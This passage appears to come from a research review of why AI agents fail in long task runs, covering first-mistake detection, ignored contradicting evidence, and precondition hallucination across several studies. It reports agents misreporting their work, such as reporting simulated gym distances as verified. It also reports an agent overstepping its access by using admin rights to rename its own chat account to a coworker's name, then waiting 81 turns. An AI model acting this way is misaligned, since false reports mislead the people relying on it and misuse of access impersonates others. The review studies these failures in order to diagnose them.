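where v is 1 if Scout's verdict on the whole run is right and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the two shares prevents an easy shortcut. Most steps are correct, so a model could label every step correct and recognize all the correct steps and none of the wrong ones. The average of the two shares would be 0.5, but their product is zero.

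Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger models. They also used it to choose among several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of terminal tasks, this raised the success rate from 81.8 to 90.2 percent, compared with 84.3 percent when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, the rate rose from 75.6 to 78.0 percent.

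Some of this gain may reflect familiarity, since Scout's training runs came from versions of the same two benchmarks. On the biology tasks, which it had never seen, success rose from 50.1 to 53.2 percent. Scout also only had to rank finished runs, which requires less precision than finding a mistake.

### Contradicting evidence that nobody used

A November 2026 study by Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to see what evidence was available when each run went wrong. Most of the runs involved answering questions that require research. The error that caused the failure came early, at a median of 18 percent of the way through the run.

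In 68 of the runs, or 72 percent, the system had, before the failure, observed or written something that contradicted the error. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's context but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it but continued anyway. Together, these two groups make up 88 percent of the runs with contradicting evidence. One agent in the second group was supposed to verify the distances to some gyms. It noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

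In 32 runs, the agent's claim or action contradicted evidence that was already in the record. In the other 36, the evidence came only later, as it did for the vending agents that assumed their goods had arrived.

Some of the fabrications concerned preconditions. A map service needs a valid key, but in one case an agent supplied the placeholder `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY`. In another, an agent gave `path_to_local_copy` as the location of a file. The tools returned success messages in such cases, which made the false premise harder to detect.

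An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the false information, and only four removed part of it. Usually, the agent made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the belief that had led to the failure. The study estimates that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have fixed the problem in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated the error.

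### Waiting 81 turns for a reply

Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate these problems with a separate run from TheAgentCompany, the simulated software company. The agent had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy it and start a server.

The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then wrote a message addressed to Alex but sent it to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended with nothing copied and the account still renamed.

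Waiting made sense only if Alex had received the question. According to the study, two observations contained evidence of the mistake, so the agent's continued belief that Alex had received it was a precondition hallucination. Waiting also produced no error message that might have led the agent to check the recipient.

The two-state chain can't account for a run like this. If every turn of waiting counted as an error, the computer-use rate would make 81 errors in a row practically impossible. The chain gives an agent the same chance of escaping the error state at every step, but this agent learned nothing by waiting, so its chance probably stayed close to zero. TRAVERSE might not label the waiting as errors, since it labels only thoughts and actions that affect the task.

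### How far to trust the annotations

Claude, a language model, annotated all 95 failed runs in the dependability study, following written instructions. The study reports no measure of agreement between Claude and human annotators using the same instructions. Models did badly at finding first mistakes in TRAVERSE, so the exact error positions may be unreliable.

The researchers compared the steps Claude chose in 88 of the runs with existing human labels. These labels mark the decisive step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. The step Claude chose was the same as the labeled step or immediately next to it in 59 percent of the runs. Overall, it was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. An earlier step is not necessarily a disagreement, because a false assumption can enter a plan before an agent acts on it.

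The 72 percent figure also covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents ignore contradicting evidence and still succeed. In a little over half of the 29 runs by Magentic-One, one of the systems, a content filter stopped the run, and the surrounding software, not an agent, produced the final answer.

### Errors that agents repair

Many errors don't spread. In a preliminary study for a tool called TRAJDEBUG, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three people mark every error in 50 failed runs. They found 381, nearly eight per run. Each run had one critical error, the earliest whose correction would have led to success. Agents later repaired 62 percent of the other 331 errors, while 31 percent persisted to the end. The remaining 7 percent were never repaired but affected nothing. For example, one agent counted four search results as two, but no later decision depended on the number.

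Critical errors don't always come early. In Qi and colleagues' larger benchmark of 486 failed runs (400 from customer service and 86 from software repair), critical errors often came in the middle or later part of a run because the agents spent the early steps gathering information. In TRAVERSE, the first mistake came on average around step 18 of 28 in flawed software runs and around step 12 of 35 in flawed computer-use runs. The 18 percent figure from the dependability study probably reflects both the study's tasks and its method of looking for the earliest false assumption.

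One of the customer-service runs shows how an error about a rule can lead to errors about the state. A customer with a budget of $200 wanted to upgrade a flight reservation to business class. Upgrading both flights would have cost $408, so the customer asked about upgrading only the outbound flight. The agent replied that this would cost $152 and offered to do it, even though its instructions required all flights in a reservation to have the same cabin class.

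When the agent tried to make the change, the system charged both flights at business fares, and the customer's gift card didn't cover the total. The agent took this for a payment problem. It tried another gift card, proposed splitting the payment in a way the system didn't support, and tried a $150 certificate, which was less than the amount due. It then repeated a payment that had already failed and finally transferred the customer to a human.

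The critical error was offering to upgrade one flight, which broke a rule. The mistake about the certificate is closer to precondition hallucination, because the agent had information showing that the balance was too low. Correcting that mistake would not have made the run succeed, since the upgrade itself was impossible.

TRAJDEBUG looks for critical errors by quoting the conflicting words, grouping errors that violate the same fact or rule, and checking whether the agent later repaired them. It found the exact step of the critical error in 34.1 percent of runs, averaged over seven sets, compared with 25.7 percent when the same model read each run directly, but it used about 40 times as many tokens.

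Qi and colleagues then gave agents advice based on TRAJDEBUG's diagnosis and had them repeat their failed tasks. Average success rose from 78.1 to 88.9 percent, but a second attempt without advice might also have solved some tasks. A stricter comparison used two sets of advice from the same generator that differed only in the step identified as critical. Using TRAJDEBUG's choice of step added only two to three points.

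### How much of this concerns preconditions?

TRAJDEBUG's instructions contain a rule that nearly matches the strict definition of precondition hallucination. Under this rule, an agent commits to an error only if it acts on a false belief, or states it without hedging, when evidence against the belief is already visible. If the evidence appears later, the error begins at the first step after that where the agent persists in the belief. Qi and colleagues don't report how many errors met this rule.

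The closest published figures measure different things:

| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Mistakes in reasoning, perception, memory, or assumptions about tools and the environment | About 20% of mistakes |
| Wang, Wen and colleagues | Errors already contradicted by the record when they entered | 34% of failed runs |
| Qi and colleagues | Critical errors that conflict with earlier context, customer service | 46.3% |
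| Qi and colleagues | Critical errors that conflict with earlier context, software | 24.1% |
| Wang, Bai and colleagues | False assumptions, where reported | 1.4–7.5% of failed runs |

The first row covers the families in TRAVERSE that contain the most relevant error types, such as planning an impossible action, believing in an unsupported state and remembering a step that never happened. Those families also include many unrelated mistakes, such as misreading the goal. Some false claims about preconditions may fall outside them, because a command that can't work in the current state may be labeled only as an invalid action.

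The figures from Qi and colleagues are probably too high as an estimate of precondition hallucination, because an agent can contradict earlier information without being wrong about an action's requirements. For example, it might leave a known fee out of a price. Annotators also agreed only modestly on the labels, with kappas of about 0.4.

The false assumptions in the last row only partly overlap with precondition hallucination. They include inventing a name for a contact form and assuming that a database has a certain column, neither of which has to contradict anything the agent observed. Believing that a failed command worked is instead counted as an environment error. Environment errors made up 11.3 percent of failures on the web and 17.3 percent in an operating system, but they also include slow pages and other disturbances.

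Planning errors accounted for 94.9 percent of the failures with the robot arms. One plan included a step in which an arm had to grasp a second cube while its gripper was already full. That failure would count as a precondition error if it were classified by the requirement that wasn't met.

In another run, an agent had to list the files in a directory. It saved the list to a new file, so the command printed nothing on the screen. The agent took the lack of output to mean that the directory contained no files and answered "0". It could have opened the new file to check.

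Based on these figures, precondition hallucination could account for anywhere from a few percent of errors to a substantial minority. The labelled runs in TRAVERSE could narrow the range. If annotators checked a random sample of 400 mistakes and found claims that contradicted an observed precondition in about 10 percent of them, the margin of error would be roughly three percentage points.
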